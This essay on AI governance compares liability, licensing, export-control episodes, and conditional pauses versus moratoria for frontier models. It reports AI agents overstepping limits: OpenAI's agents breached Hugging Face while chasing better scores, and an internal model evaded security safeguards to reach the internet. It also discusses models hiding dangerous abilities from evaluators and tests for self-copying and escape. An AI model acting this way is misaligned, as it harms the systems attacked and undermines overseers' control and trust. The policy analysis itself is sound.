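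Whether the firm can pay matters most for catastrophes. Ramakrishnan describes a developer with $5 billion in assets that risks causing $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns follow from his figures, on the assumption that the developer can lose no more than its $5 billion:

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to everyone | Expected loss to the developer |
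|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, with cost and expected harm totalling $400 million. Under strict liability, the developer picks the basic one, at $60 million. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives better incentives because a developer that takes enough care can escape liability. This works if a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, since the developer will then pay $50 million for it and owe nothing. But if the court would insist on the comprehensive programme, the developer does better to stay with the basic one and risk bankruptcy.

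Weil's punitive damages could do better than either rule. Suppose the chance of a smaller accident that ends in court is the same under each programme, and that the jury then charges the developer for the expected harm. The comprehensive programme becomes the cheapest choice once that chance exceeds about one in six. Below that, the developer stops at the advanced programme, or at the basic one if such accidents are very rare. How well punitive damages work therefore depends heavily on how often dangerous systems cause small accidents first.

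Lawsuits are also uncertain. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that an AI system was involved, let alone which one. Other companies may have modified the model or built tools around it, and thousands of people may each have lost too little to sue. If victims sued and won only 40% of the time, the $5 million test would save only $4 million on average, so the developer would skip it. Under negligence, a victim would also have to show that the missing test would have prevented the injury, which is difficult with systems that nobody fully understands. Weil counts this in favour of strict liability. Ramakrishnan answers that judges have often relaxed such requirements when a whole class of victims would otherwise lose, most importantly in asbestos cases.

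Liability costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after something has gone wrong, while a regulator has to supervise everyone. Under strict liability, courts also don't have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a highly technical field. Weil's scheme loses much of that saving in the largest cases, where the jury has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that didn't occur.

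### Does strict liability charge developers too much?

AI also benefits people who never pay for it. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that a developer that bears all the costs of its systems, but receives only part of the benefits, will hold back useful ones. Weil would reward the benefits directly through grants, tax credits and prizes, rather than excuse developers from liability for the harms.

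Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy doesn't affect individual decisions about what a model will do. Suppose people ask a chatbot how much of a common medicine is safe to take. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses the answer to harm themselves, it will make the chatbot refuse far too often, however large its research grant. The developer also shouldn't have to pay because a model that is good at sending emails helped a criminal spread malware. Weil's rule could be limited to abnormally dangerous abilities, but a court would then have to draw a line somewhere between finding a flaw in simple code and attacking a power grid. Ramakrishnan thinks judges would draw it by deciding how much caution each ability calls for, which is already the test in negligence law. His objection is convincing for chatbots and medical advice, but less so for an activity like the worm experiment,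 which only a few companies carry out and which stays under their control.

In *Rethinking Robot Liability* (Boston College Law Review, 2026), Henderson rejects strict liability for AI as a category, partly because an AI treadmill doesn't pose the same risk as an AI demolition robot. Henderson argues that negligence and product liability have long coped with new technologies, that insurance can cover many of the losses for which nobody is legally at fault, and that no theory of tort law justifies separate rules for harm done by AI. Weil could accept the point about treadmills, since his proposal concerns frontier models. For activities that could end in catastrophe, Henderson recommends legislation written for the particular field, which might include a rule like Weil's.

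Another objection is that tort law develops slowly. Most cases settle, and the rest can take years or decades. Weil agrees, and wants legislatures to announce the rules before the first big case, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues cite the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as an example of such a law. It limited the liability of American nuclear operators and required them to insure up to the limit. Weil thinks this is the wrong model for AI because nobody can yet write rules that would make an AI system safe no matter how capable it is. Regulators do know how to make a reactor safe, so the public can reasonably carry the remaining risk.

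In 2024, Ramakrishnan argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. He has since moved further from Weil's position, and now thinks developers need a legal duty to investigate their risks, with independent parties checking that they do, because highly dangerous capabilities have begun to appear. In February 2026, Weil was still defending liability as the "central pillar" of AI governance, in a talk announced in Harvard's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

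### The limits Weil concedes

Weil's scheme depends on warning accidents, which cause harm small enough for the developer to pay for but reveal a much larger risk. If developers and insurers expect few of these accidents, the threat of punitive damages is weak. A system that behaved well until it could do something terrible would cause none. Developers might also find that the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents do little to prevent large ones. Weil sees no strong reason to expect either problem, but accepts that both are possible.

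Courts wouldn't hold a developer liable for some of the harms it contributes to. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model's weights and Chinese developers learn from it. OpenAI then hurries to stay ahead, takes less care and releases a system that injures people. Meta's decision contributed to the injuries, but no court would make it pay. Liability also wouldn't cover election interference, because the damage isn't to any one person's body or property. For harms like these, Weil would allow some direct regulation, perhaps including rules on open models.

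Another gap is that liability is hard to enforce against foreign developers. A company can move abroad, and a judgment may be worthless if the company has no assets in the country. A treaty in which the United States and China enforced each other's judgments would help a great deal, but Weil doubts that it is feasible. Liability also doesn't work well if a government takes over its AI companies, or if another state's hackers steal a model that no private company could have protected.

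### After the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents was much like the imagined worm. On September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit relies on California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who accesses a system "knowingly and without permission". It also relies on a state law, in force since January, that bars defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

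The law on autonomous AI removes one excuse but doesn't make liability strict, so what OpenAI knew still matters. The suit alleges that it knew hundreds of its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Ordinary negligence law might not have helped Hugging Face either because, as Ramakrishnan explains, it protects mainly against injury and property damage, and covers purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. He proposes that courts recognise a duty to guard against releasing agents that do what would be a crime if a person did it. Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, a court would probably have had to decide only whether running attack agents without the usual safeguards was abnormally dangerous, and what loss it caused.

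Under Weil's rule, the punitive damages would have been much larger than the compensation, since the agents did limited damage. If a jury thought the experiment had carried a one in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, it would have added $100 million. If it thought the chance was one in 1,000, it would have added $1 billion. The plaintiffs could have pointed out that hundreds of agents joined an attack that they recognised as wrong. OpenAI could have answered that the agents were only pursuing better scores. Weil would want a large award here, because the precautions that would have stopped this attack, such as better isolation and acting on the June alert, would also make a worse escape less likely.

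The prospect of $100 million might also have made Hugging Face more willing to sue. Companies that work together often prefer not to go to court, and Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

If the duty to insure applied only to deployment, it would not have covered the accident, because most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. The longer version of the proposal, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024), would also require insurance for training.

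The summer's events give some support to Weil's argument about warning accidents, since such small accidents don't seem to be rare. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release.

But all of these accidents happened during testing. If developers had to pay for every accident in a test, they would contain their tests better or run fewer of them. They would be tempted to skip a test when the harm it might prevent is too large or too hard to trace for anyone to collect damages. A legal duty to test would forbid this, which is a good reason to keep one even where liability is strict.

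### Europe's rule for defective software

The European Union will soon have a form of strict liability for software. Its Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for the harm their defective products cause. A revision adopted in 2024 counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The revised directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

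Victims must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes either one excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can sue the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU, which partly addresses the difficulty of suing foreign developers.

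The Directive is much narrower than Weil's proposal. Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used it. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, but not for property or data used only for work. The Directive provides for compensation but not punitive damages. A manufacturer can also usually escape liability by proving that, given the state of scientific knowledge, nobody could have discovered the defect while it controlled the product, though member states may remove this defence for some products. Where the defence applies, liability still depends on detection, because the developer doesn't pay if no test could have found the danger.

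## Licensing developers and models

Under licensing, a developer needs a public authority's approval before it can go ahead, whereas under strict liability it can go ahead and pay for any harm later. Whether licensing can work without detecting danger depends on the authority's requirements, which could rely almost entirely on tests for dangerous capabilities or hardly use them at all.

### What a licence would forbid

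An authority can license a company, a training run or a release, and each kind of licence has precedents in other industries.

| Licence for | Illegal without it | What the authority can examine | Similar rule elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company | Any frontier development by that company | Its security, staff, finances and past conduct | Opening a bank |
| A training run | Starting that run | The company, plus its plans and forecasts for the model | Flying an experimental aircraft |
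| A release | Offering that model to the public | The finished model | Selling a new drug |

A licensed developer could train and release new models without further approval, as long as it met the licence's conditions. A release licence would apply to each model, but wouldn't cover training or internal use. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) says that licensing only at release may be too late for models capable of large-scale harm. Someone could steal a model before its release, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

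A training licence would cover those cases, but the authority would have to decide whether to grant it before there was a model to test, so it could rely less on test results than it could for a licence required later.

### Proposals from 2023 and 2024

*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records a Senate subcommittee hearing held on May 16, 2023. When Senator John Kennedy asked for two or three reforms, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, such as one for whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent experts would audit compliance. Altman told another senator that he had in mind future, far more general systems, not the models of 2023. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology, wanted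 a safety review like that of the American drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration, and an agency that could later recall a system. IBM's Christina Montgomery preferred rules for particular uses of AI and didn't think a new agency was necessary.

Altman's plan requires measuring capability twice, first to decide which projects need a licence and then to decide which models get one. The first measurement is difficult for training projects, because there is no model to measure yet.

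Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that September. The outline from Blumenthal's office describes something closer to a company licence, administered by an independent oversight body. It would cover developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Developers would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit applicants. The outline requires a testing programme but doesn't say that a model has to pass, so, read literally, it would let a company keep its licence despite alarming test results.

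Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for the riskiest activities, and they doubted that the models available in 2023 justified it. To get a development licence, a company might have to protect its models from theft, keep registers of risks and incidents, and assess the risks before each new training run. One of their precedents is the American programme for dangerous pathogens and toxins. Most people who hold these must register, follow handling rules, undergo security checks and accept inspections. The programme applies to listed pathogens and toxins, so nobody has to show that a particular laboratory is about to cause an outbreak.

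The most detailed scheme is in *Certified Safe* (2024), which adapts the Federal Aviation Administration's process for certifying new types of aircraft. A developer needs authorisation for any training run above a compute threshold. To get it, the developer submits details of the model, a timetable and a forecast of the model's capabilities during training, and the regulator verifies the developer's security. During training, the developer and the regulator agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to demonstrate each one. Afterwards the developer runs the experiments, the regulator checks them, and a successful model gets a document that sets out where and how the developer may deploy it.

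None of the people who made these proposals saw testing as a rival to licensing. Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to invest in standards and evaluation methods first, and *Certified Safe* lists better evaluations as its first urgent recommendation. A leading developer had also asked for licensing in the Senate, and one American poll from January 2022 had found 52% support for approving some AI systems in advance. This evidence counts against the idea that testing drew support away from licensing at the start. But making licences depend on good tests gave anyone who found the tests inadequate a reason to put off licensing.

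### What the drug regulator can see

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine how far Marcus's analogy holds. They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a firm run tests and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. President Biden's executive order called for developers to report test results but gave nobody a veto over releases, so it wasn't approval regulation. Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that a House bill from September 2026 would give the National Security Agency full access to powerful models before release. The bill would amount to approval regulation only if someone could then refuse the release.

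Tests tend to improve when a regulator can veto a product. The regulator usually wants more evidence than the firm would have collected on its own, and a drug company with other products in development wants a good reputation with the officials who will judge those products.

The FDA can work this way because of conditions that took most of a century to develop. It regulates molecules, which stay the same from the trial to the pharmacy. It knows which firms are testing drugs and can follow the trials. The list of likely harms, such as liver damage, is manageable, and trials include enough patients to estimate how often each occurs. Secretly selling an unapproved drug on a large scale is hard, partly because health insurers pay only for recognised products.

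Frontier models meet few of these conditions. Customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear when the result should count as a new product. A failed drug is harmless if nobody takes it, but someone can steal a model that was withheld from release and run it. Businesses that deploy a model may not know enough about it to test it properly. Nobody can put a probability on many of the possible harms, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this last problem to the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

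They conclude that the main obstacles to licensing are enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk, though they don't consider either permanent. Large training runs are visible to the companies that supply the computing power, and high costs may keep the number of developers small. Countries with weaker rules might attract developers, but in drug regulation, Europe's looser system moved towards the stricter American one.

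### What an authority could judge

A licence based on test results depends almost completely on whether the tests detect dangers. An authority can already act on a bad result, but a good one may only mean that nobody ran the right test. In 1937, the laboratory of the company S.E. Massengill checked a liquid form of a common drug for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and cleared it for sale. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. Nobody had tested it for toxicity, according to *Certified Safe*. Toxicologists now know to run that test, but AI evaluators can't be sure what the equivalent test is for AI.

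A **safety case** is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An authority could judge one today if the claim was modest, for example that a model is too weak to help anyone make a weapon. It couldn't if the model might be hiding its abilities, for the reasons Barnett and Thiergart gave. A safety case still depends heavily on detection, but gaps in the evidence count against the applicant, so most applications would fail if testing became impossible.

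Inspectors can check a developer's information security by finding out who has access to a model's weights and hiring people to try to steal them. This is probably the most useful check an authority can make now, although the standard has to rise as models get better at breaking into networks. It requires only a rough idea of how bad a theft would be, not a test for dangerous capabilities.

**Governance and staff.** It is easy to check that a company has a safety team, an incident register and somebody with the power to stop a training run, but much harder to know whether that person would use the power. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that constraints on development and deployment can be verified, reported and independently audited. Banking gives an idea of the effort involved. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies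 employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that regulators observe hundreds or even thousands of indicators for each bank every quarter. Conditions on governance and staff depend little on detection, unless they specify what the company must do about bad test results.

A license can require a developer to hold insurance or capital. An official can check a policy or a balance sheet in an afternoon. With insurance, the harder job of judging the risk passes to the insurer, which has to set a price whether or not good tests exist. Neither requirement helps much with uninsurable risks.

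A company's incident record is informative only if the company reports its incidents, and a new company has no record. Relying on records also means detecting harm after it happens instead of danger beforehand. Judging companies this way can punish honesty, because the company that reports the most incidents looks the worst, so an authority might do better to refuse licences for concealment than for accidents. Even the FDA struggles to get information about a product after approving it. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research.

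### One developer, two applications

Suppose a developer has just trained a new model and applies for two licences. The first authority looks at security and governance. Its inspectors try to steal the weights and fail, interview the staff, and confirm that the head of safety can stop a run. They never open the model. The second authority looks only at the model. Its evaluators spend a month trying to get dangerous behaviour out of it, find none above the threshold, and never ask where the weights are stored. The developer gets both licences. How much protection each one gives depends on what goes wrong:

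| What goes wrong | Security and governance licence | Test-based licence |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a dangerous skill that evaluators know how to test for | None, unless the conditions require tests and action on the results | Good |
| The model has a dangerous skill that it hides or that nobody thought to test for | Some before release, from isolation and monitoring; none after | None |
| Someone steals the weights | Good against most thieves | None |
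| Agents break out during training or internal testing | Some, if staff act on the alerts | None, because the licence comes later |
| A customer's tools make the model far more capable | None | None, unless the authority tests again |

In the first row, the evaluators would have found the skill and the second authority would have refused the licence. The first authority would have licensed the developer anyway, since an excellent company can build a very dangerous model. The two licences cover mostly different failures, so requiring both would make sense. But neither authority would catch a hidden skill in a released model, the case that most worries critics of testing. The first authority could guard against it only by deciding that no company, however well run, should release models of that size or kind, which would no longer be a judgment about the applicant.

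An authority that licenses developers and one that licenses models would also make different mistakes. The first would refuse a careless company whose model is weak and harmless. The second would approve the model, and the company might then train a much stronger one.

### Eighteen days of export licensing

In June 2026, the US government imposed something close to a release licence on one company, Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter on June 12 requiring Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or transferring them to any foreign person. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order that withheld authority for mandatory licensing. Mills reports that the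 trigger was a method for getting around the models' safeguards, which could have given users unrestricted help with cyberattacks. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it withdrew Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from everyone.

Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this use of export law as unprecedented. The Commerce Department sent an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis doubtful. One of the rules cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users from listed countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter covered all foreigners. Export law can also treat showing technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But someone who uses Fable sees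 only its answers, not its weights or code, and the government previously classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could argue that a rival might copy the model through distillation. The essay's answer is that the rules on showing technology to foreigners exempt compiled software, even though people can reverse engineer it.

A legal technology company sued on June 23. Three days later, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 without a licence (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). Mills puts the list at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, citing an evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored Fable 5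 the next day. In July, the head of the export control bureau told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

The episode shows how quickly a licence requirement can take a model off the market. But it was not much of a structural measure, since it apparently began when a specific weakness was discovered and ended with a new assessment. It also had no published criteria, so other developers couldn't learn from it what they would need to do. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

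The federal testing framework that followed is formally voluntary. In late July, Hess (2026) noted in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was unclear whether it would be voluntary in practice. A company that had seen Anthropic lose two products overnight might well hesitate to decline. In October, Conner still listed as open questions which models the framework covers and whether participating developers may share their models with other governments.

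### Refusing in ignorance

The June letter illustrates sceptics' fear that a licensing regulator with no science of AI risk will base its decisions on politics, reputation or the most recent scare. The incentives that work well for drugs could then do harm. A drug company has to run good trials to please the FDA, because the FDA knows what a good trial looks like, but an AI developer might do better to please a regulator without that knowledge by hiring its former officials.

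Supporters of strict licensing can answer that a regulator who lacks evidence can refuse every application until the applicant supplies it, rather than guess, which at least treats all developers alike. Carpenter and Ezell come close to this view when they concede that learning by trial and error works badly for catastrophic risks, because the first bad error may be irreversible. But they also warn against adopting the most restrictive rule just because someone can imagine the end of the world.

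Uncertainty about the chance of disaster favours refusing a licence only if delay is fairly cheap. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion, and refusing a licence for a year would prevent it but cost society $5 billion in lost benefits. Refusal is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 0.5%. One expert puts the chance at 0.01% and another at 5%. A regulator that picks whichever expert it likes is deciding arbitrarily. If it averages the two estimates, it should refuse unless it gives the optimist more than about 90% of the weight, because the higher figure dominates the average. But if the year's delay would cost $50 billion, the break-even chance is 5%, and no average of the two estimates would exceed it. The cost of delay is also uncertain, because the benefits of a frontier model are hard to estimate.

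Even a law that requires approval can favour the applicant when the regulator is unsure. After the Massengill deaths, Congress made drug companies submit evidence of safety, but the 1938 law gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse a drug. If the agency hadn't decided by then, the drug was in effect approved. Congress extended the limit to 180 days in 1962, as *Certified Safe* recounts. An AI licensing law would need to specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline, and that clause could matter more than the licensing criteria.

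Refusing a license also produces no new evidence about how a model behaves in use. Drug regulators address this problem by letting companies try unapproved drugs on a limited number of patients under supervision, and aviation regulators issue special certificates for experimental aircraft. An AI authority could license a monitored release to a few hundred vetted users before deciding on a wider one. This would work for models that are dangerous mainly when the public can use them, but much less well for a model that might break out of its developer's systems, because the supervised trial would itself be risky. An authority that refused to license such a model for lack of evidence might have no safe way to gather more, so the refusal could last indefinitely.

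## Pauses triggered by test results and unconditional moratoria

A licensing authority that refuses every applicant has in effect declared a moratorium. Developers have mostly promised conditional pauses instead, which let work continue until a specified result or event occurs. A conditional pause is easier to agree on because a company can promise to stop later without anyone having to show that it should stop now. But the company then has to recognize when the condition has been met, and actually stop.

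### The parts of a conditional pause

A conditional pause needs a trigger (the result or event that starts it), a response (what the developer then stops doing), and a condition for resuming, so that people know what to work on during the pause. It also needs a margin for error between the trigger and the point of danger, because tests are imprecise and models improve between tests.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, tied pauses to test results. It defined several "AI Safety Levels", each with its own required safeguards. If a test suggested that a model was close to the next level and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic could resume training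 once the safeguards were ready.

Anthropic expressed the margin in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It would test after every fourfold increase, and its tests were meant to flag a model while its effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. Suppose a model passes at 1 unit. If the tests work as designed, it won't become dangerous before 6 units, and the next test comes at 4, a factor of 1.5 below that. Without the margin, a model could narrowly pass at 1 unit and become dangerous at 1.1, well before the next test.

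The policy's weak point was its sixfold margin. In the October 2024 entry of its public policy history, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that margin. It had relied on rough estimates because its techniques couldn't predict with confidence how far a model was from a threshold. Anthropic dropped the figure from the version it published that month. Barnett and Thiergart raised the same problem about precursor capabilities.

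In October 2024, Anthropic also stopped treating the ability to survive and spread autonomously as a trigger for stronger safeguards, and made it a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing. In May 2025, eight days before it released the first model under its third level of protection, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a reason for each change, and the reasons have some merit. For example, few employees could steal a model, and the main worry at that level was large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded one. Still, a promise doesn't constrain a company much if the company can revise it shortly before it applies.

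An event can also trigger a pause. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. This kind of trigger doesn't require a good test, but something has to go wrong first.

### What developers still promise

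On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research. It said that ruling this out was getting harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, it rewrote the policy and dropped its general commitment to pause. On December 2, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of the policy, from July, as current.

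| | First version (2023) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Tests suggest that a model is close to the next safety level | A model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress |
| Margin for error | A factor of six in effective compute | No fixed figure |
| Response | Pause training and deployment if safeguards aren't ready | Delay both, but only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its close rivals have strong safety measures |
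| Condition for resuming | The required safeguards are in place | A strong argument that the risk is contained, or safeguards as good as the rivals'; with a clear lead, also the loss of that lead |

The new trigger is very hard to meet. If effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold for the pace to double. In July, Anthropic clarified that a steady overall pace would not meet the trigger, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help.

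Anthropic has not committed to delaying anything if rivals are close behind and careless. This is a large gap in the response, because a race is probably most dangerous then. Anthropic argues that if one developer stops while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do useful safety research. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, as it was before it had a policy.

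The gap may already matter. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic said in the autumn that it had met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks. He called the delay proactive and wrote that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". With rivals that close, Anthropic seems unlikely to have had clear evidence that none would soon match it, so the policy doesn't seem to have required the delay.

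OpenAI's commitment is worded more firmly. In its April 2025 framework revision, it promised to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Its partial pause of work on Astra in August 2026 is the best example so far of such a commitment having an effect. But the revision also let OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announced the change publicly, judged that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and kept its own safeguards more protective.

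Google DeepMind promised less from the start. Under its 2024 framework, if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold, or take other steps such as more precise testing. In February 2025 it softened this commitment, so that a response plan "may" include a hold. But that September it extended its safety reviews to cover large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research, as well as public launches.

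### The 2023 dispute

In October 2023, an Anthropic researcher defended policies like these as "pauses done right", mostly on political grounds. Campaigners for an immediate pause had to persuade people that the next models were too dangerous to train, which few believed in 2023. For a conditional pause, they needed agreement only on which future test result would be alarming. A company would also know in advance what it had to do before resuming, and governments could later turn the commitment into law.

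Critics argued that under this arrangement, a company would keep building larger models unless its own evaluators managed to draw out a dangerous ability, and would then add just enough safeguards to pass the test. They said the evaluators would have reasons not to find anything, since a finding could delay a product and cost the company revenue.

In one of their examples, evaluators have a month to test whether a model can copy itself from machine to machine. The model fails, and the company releases it. Other people then build better tools for using the internet and train models to earn money, and soon the model can copy itself easily. By then the public is used to it, so the company raises its threshold. Even a clear warning might not persuade outsiders. Politicians could dismiss a laboratory test as unrealistic, and a military might want the ability that alarmed the evaluators.

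The critics also worried that regulators might come to see these policies as the main protection against catastrophe and not bother with liability or with rules for existing models. Defenders answered that they had never wanted to rely on the policies alone, and that liability sounded like a good addition. Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre that METR grew out of, supported the policies but wrote that a long, well-enforced global pause would reduce the risk further if the world were willing to adopt one. Much of the dispute was therefore about whether people would treat a conditional pause as a step towards a stronger measure or as a substitute for one.

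Later events partly supported both sides. The frameworks helped shape legislation, as the defenders had hoped. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for California's and New York's laws and for the EU's AI Act. But the commitment to pause was largely left out of legislation and remained in the companies' own documents, which they could change.

Anthropic's rewrite supports the critics more directly. One of them recalled in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses was tied so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. OpenAI's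 Astra pause six months later suggests that this last view goes too far, although the pause lasted only weeks and OpenAI itself decided when to end it.

### The case for stopping without a test

The best-known call for a moratorium is the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023. It asked all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety rules. If they wouldn't, it asked governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading developer stopped. Elon Musk, one of the signatories, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

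The letter set a minimum length for the pause but no clear condition for ending it. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, set no minimum length but called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The burden of proof would be on whoever wanted the ban lifted. Existing systems and most AI development could continue. The signatories ranged from the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

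On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned a version of this idea into a bill. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, combines three kinds of rule:

- a permanent ban on superintelligence
- a moratorium on advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set clear rules
- licensing after that, with companies submitting plans before development and getting approval before deployment

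The new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. Companies that broke the rules would face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The United States would also seek agreements to stop superintelligence elsewhere, using export controls as one tool.

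The bill's moratorium is a structural measure, but its ban on superintelligence depends on evaluating what a system can do. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The new department would be responsible for the evaluation. It would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities throughout their existence and supervise the removal of any it found, such as the ability to resist being shut down.

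The definition is also much broader than the one in the 2025 statement, which covered systems that significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Amodei writes that AI is already overtaking people "in domain after domain", so a prosecutor might argue that some existing models match human performance across a broad enough range. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Because almost any chatbot can deceive somebody, the department would have to decide how much deception counts, which again means setting a threshold and testing for it.

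Casar said some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own risk tolerance. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". President Trump had told the United Nations a day earlier that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, but it had little chance in a Republican Congress, according to the Associated Press's *"It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'"* (2026).

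### When a moratorium is worth its cost

A simple model shows what the choice between the two kinds of pause depends on. A developer is about to build its next model. Let

- q be the chance that the model is catastrophic
- s be the chance that a test catches it if it is
- f be the chance that the test raises a false alarm if it isn't
- c be the cost of a pause, including lost benefits
- L be the loss from a catastrophe

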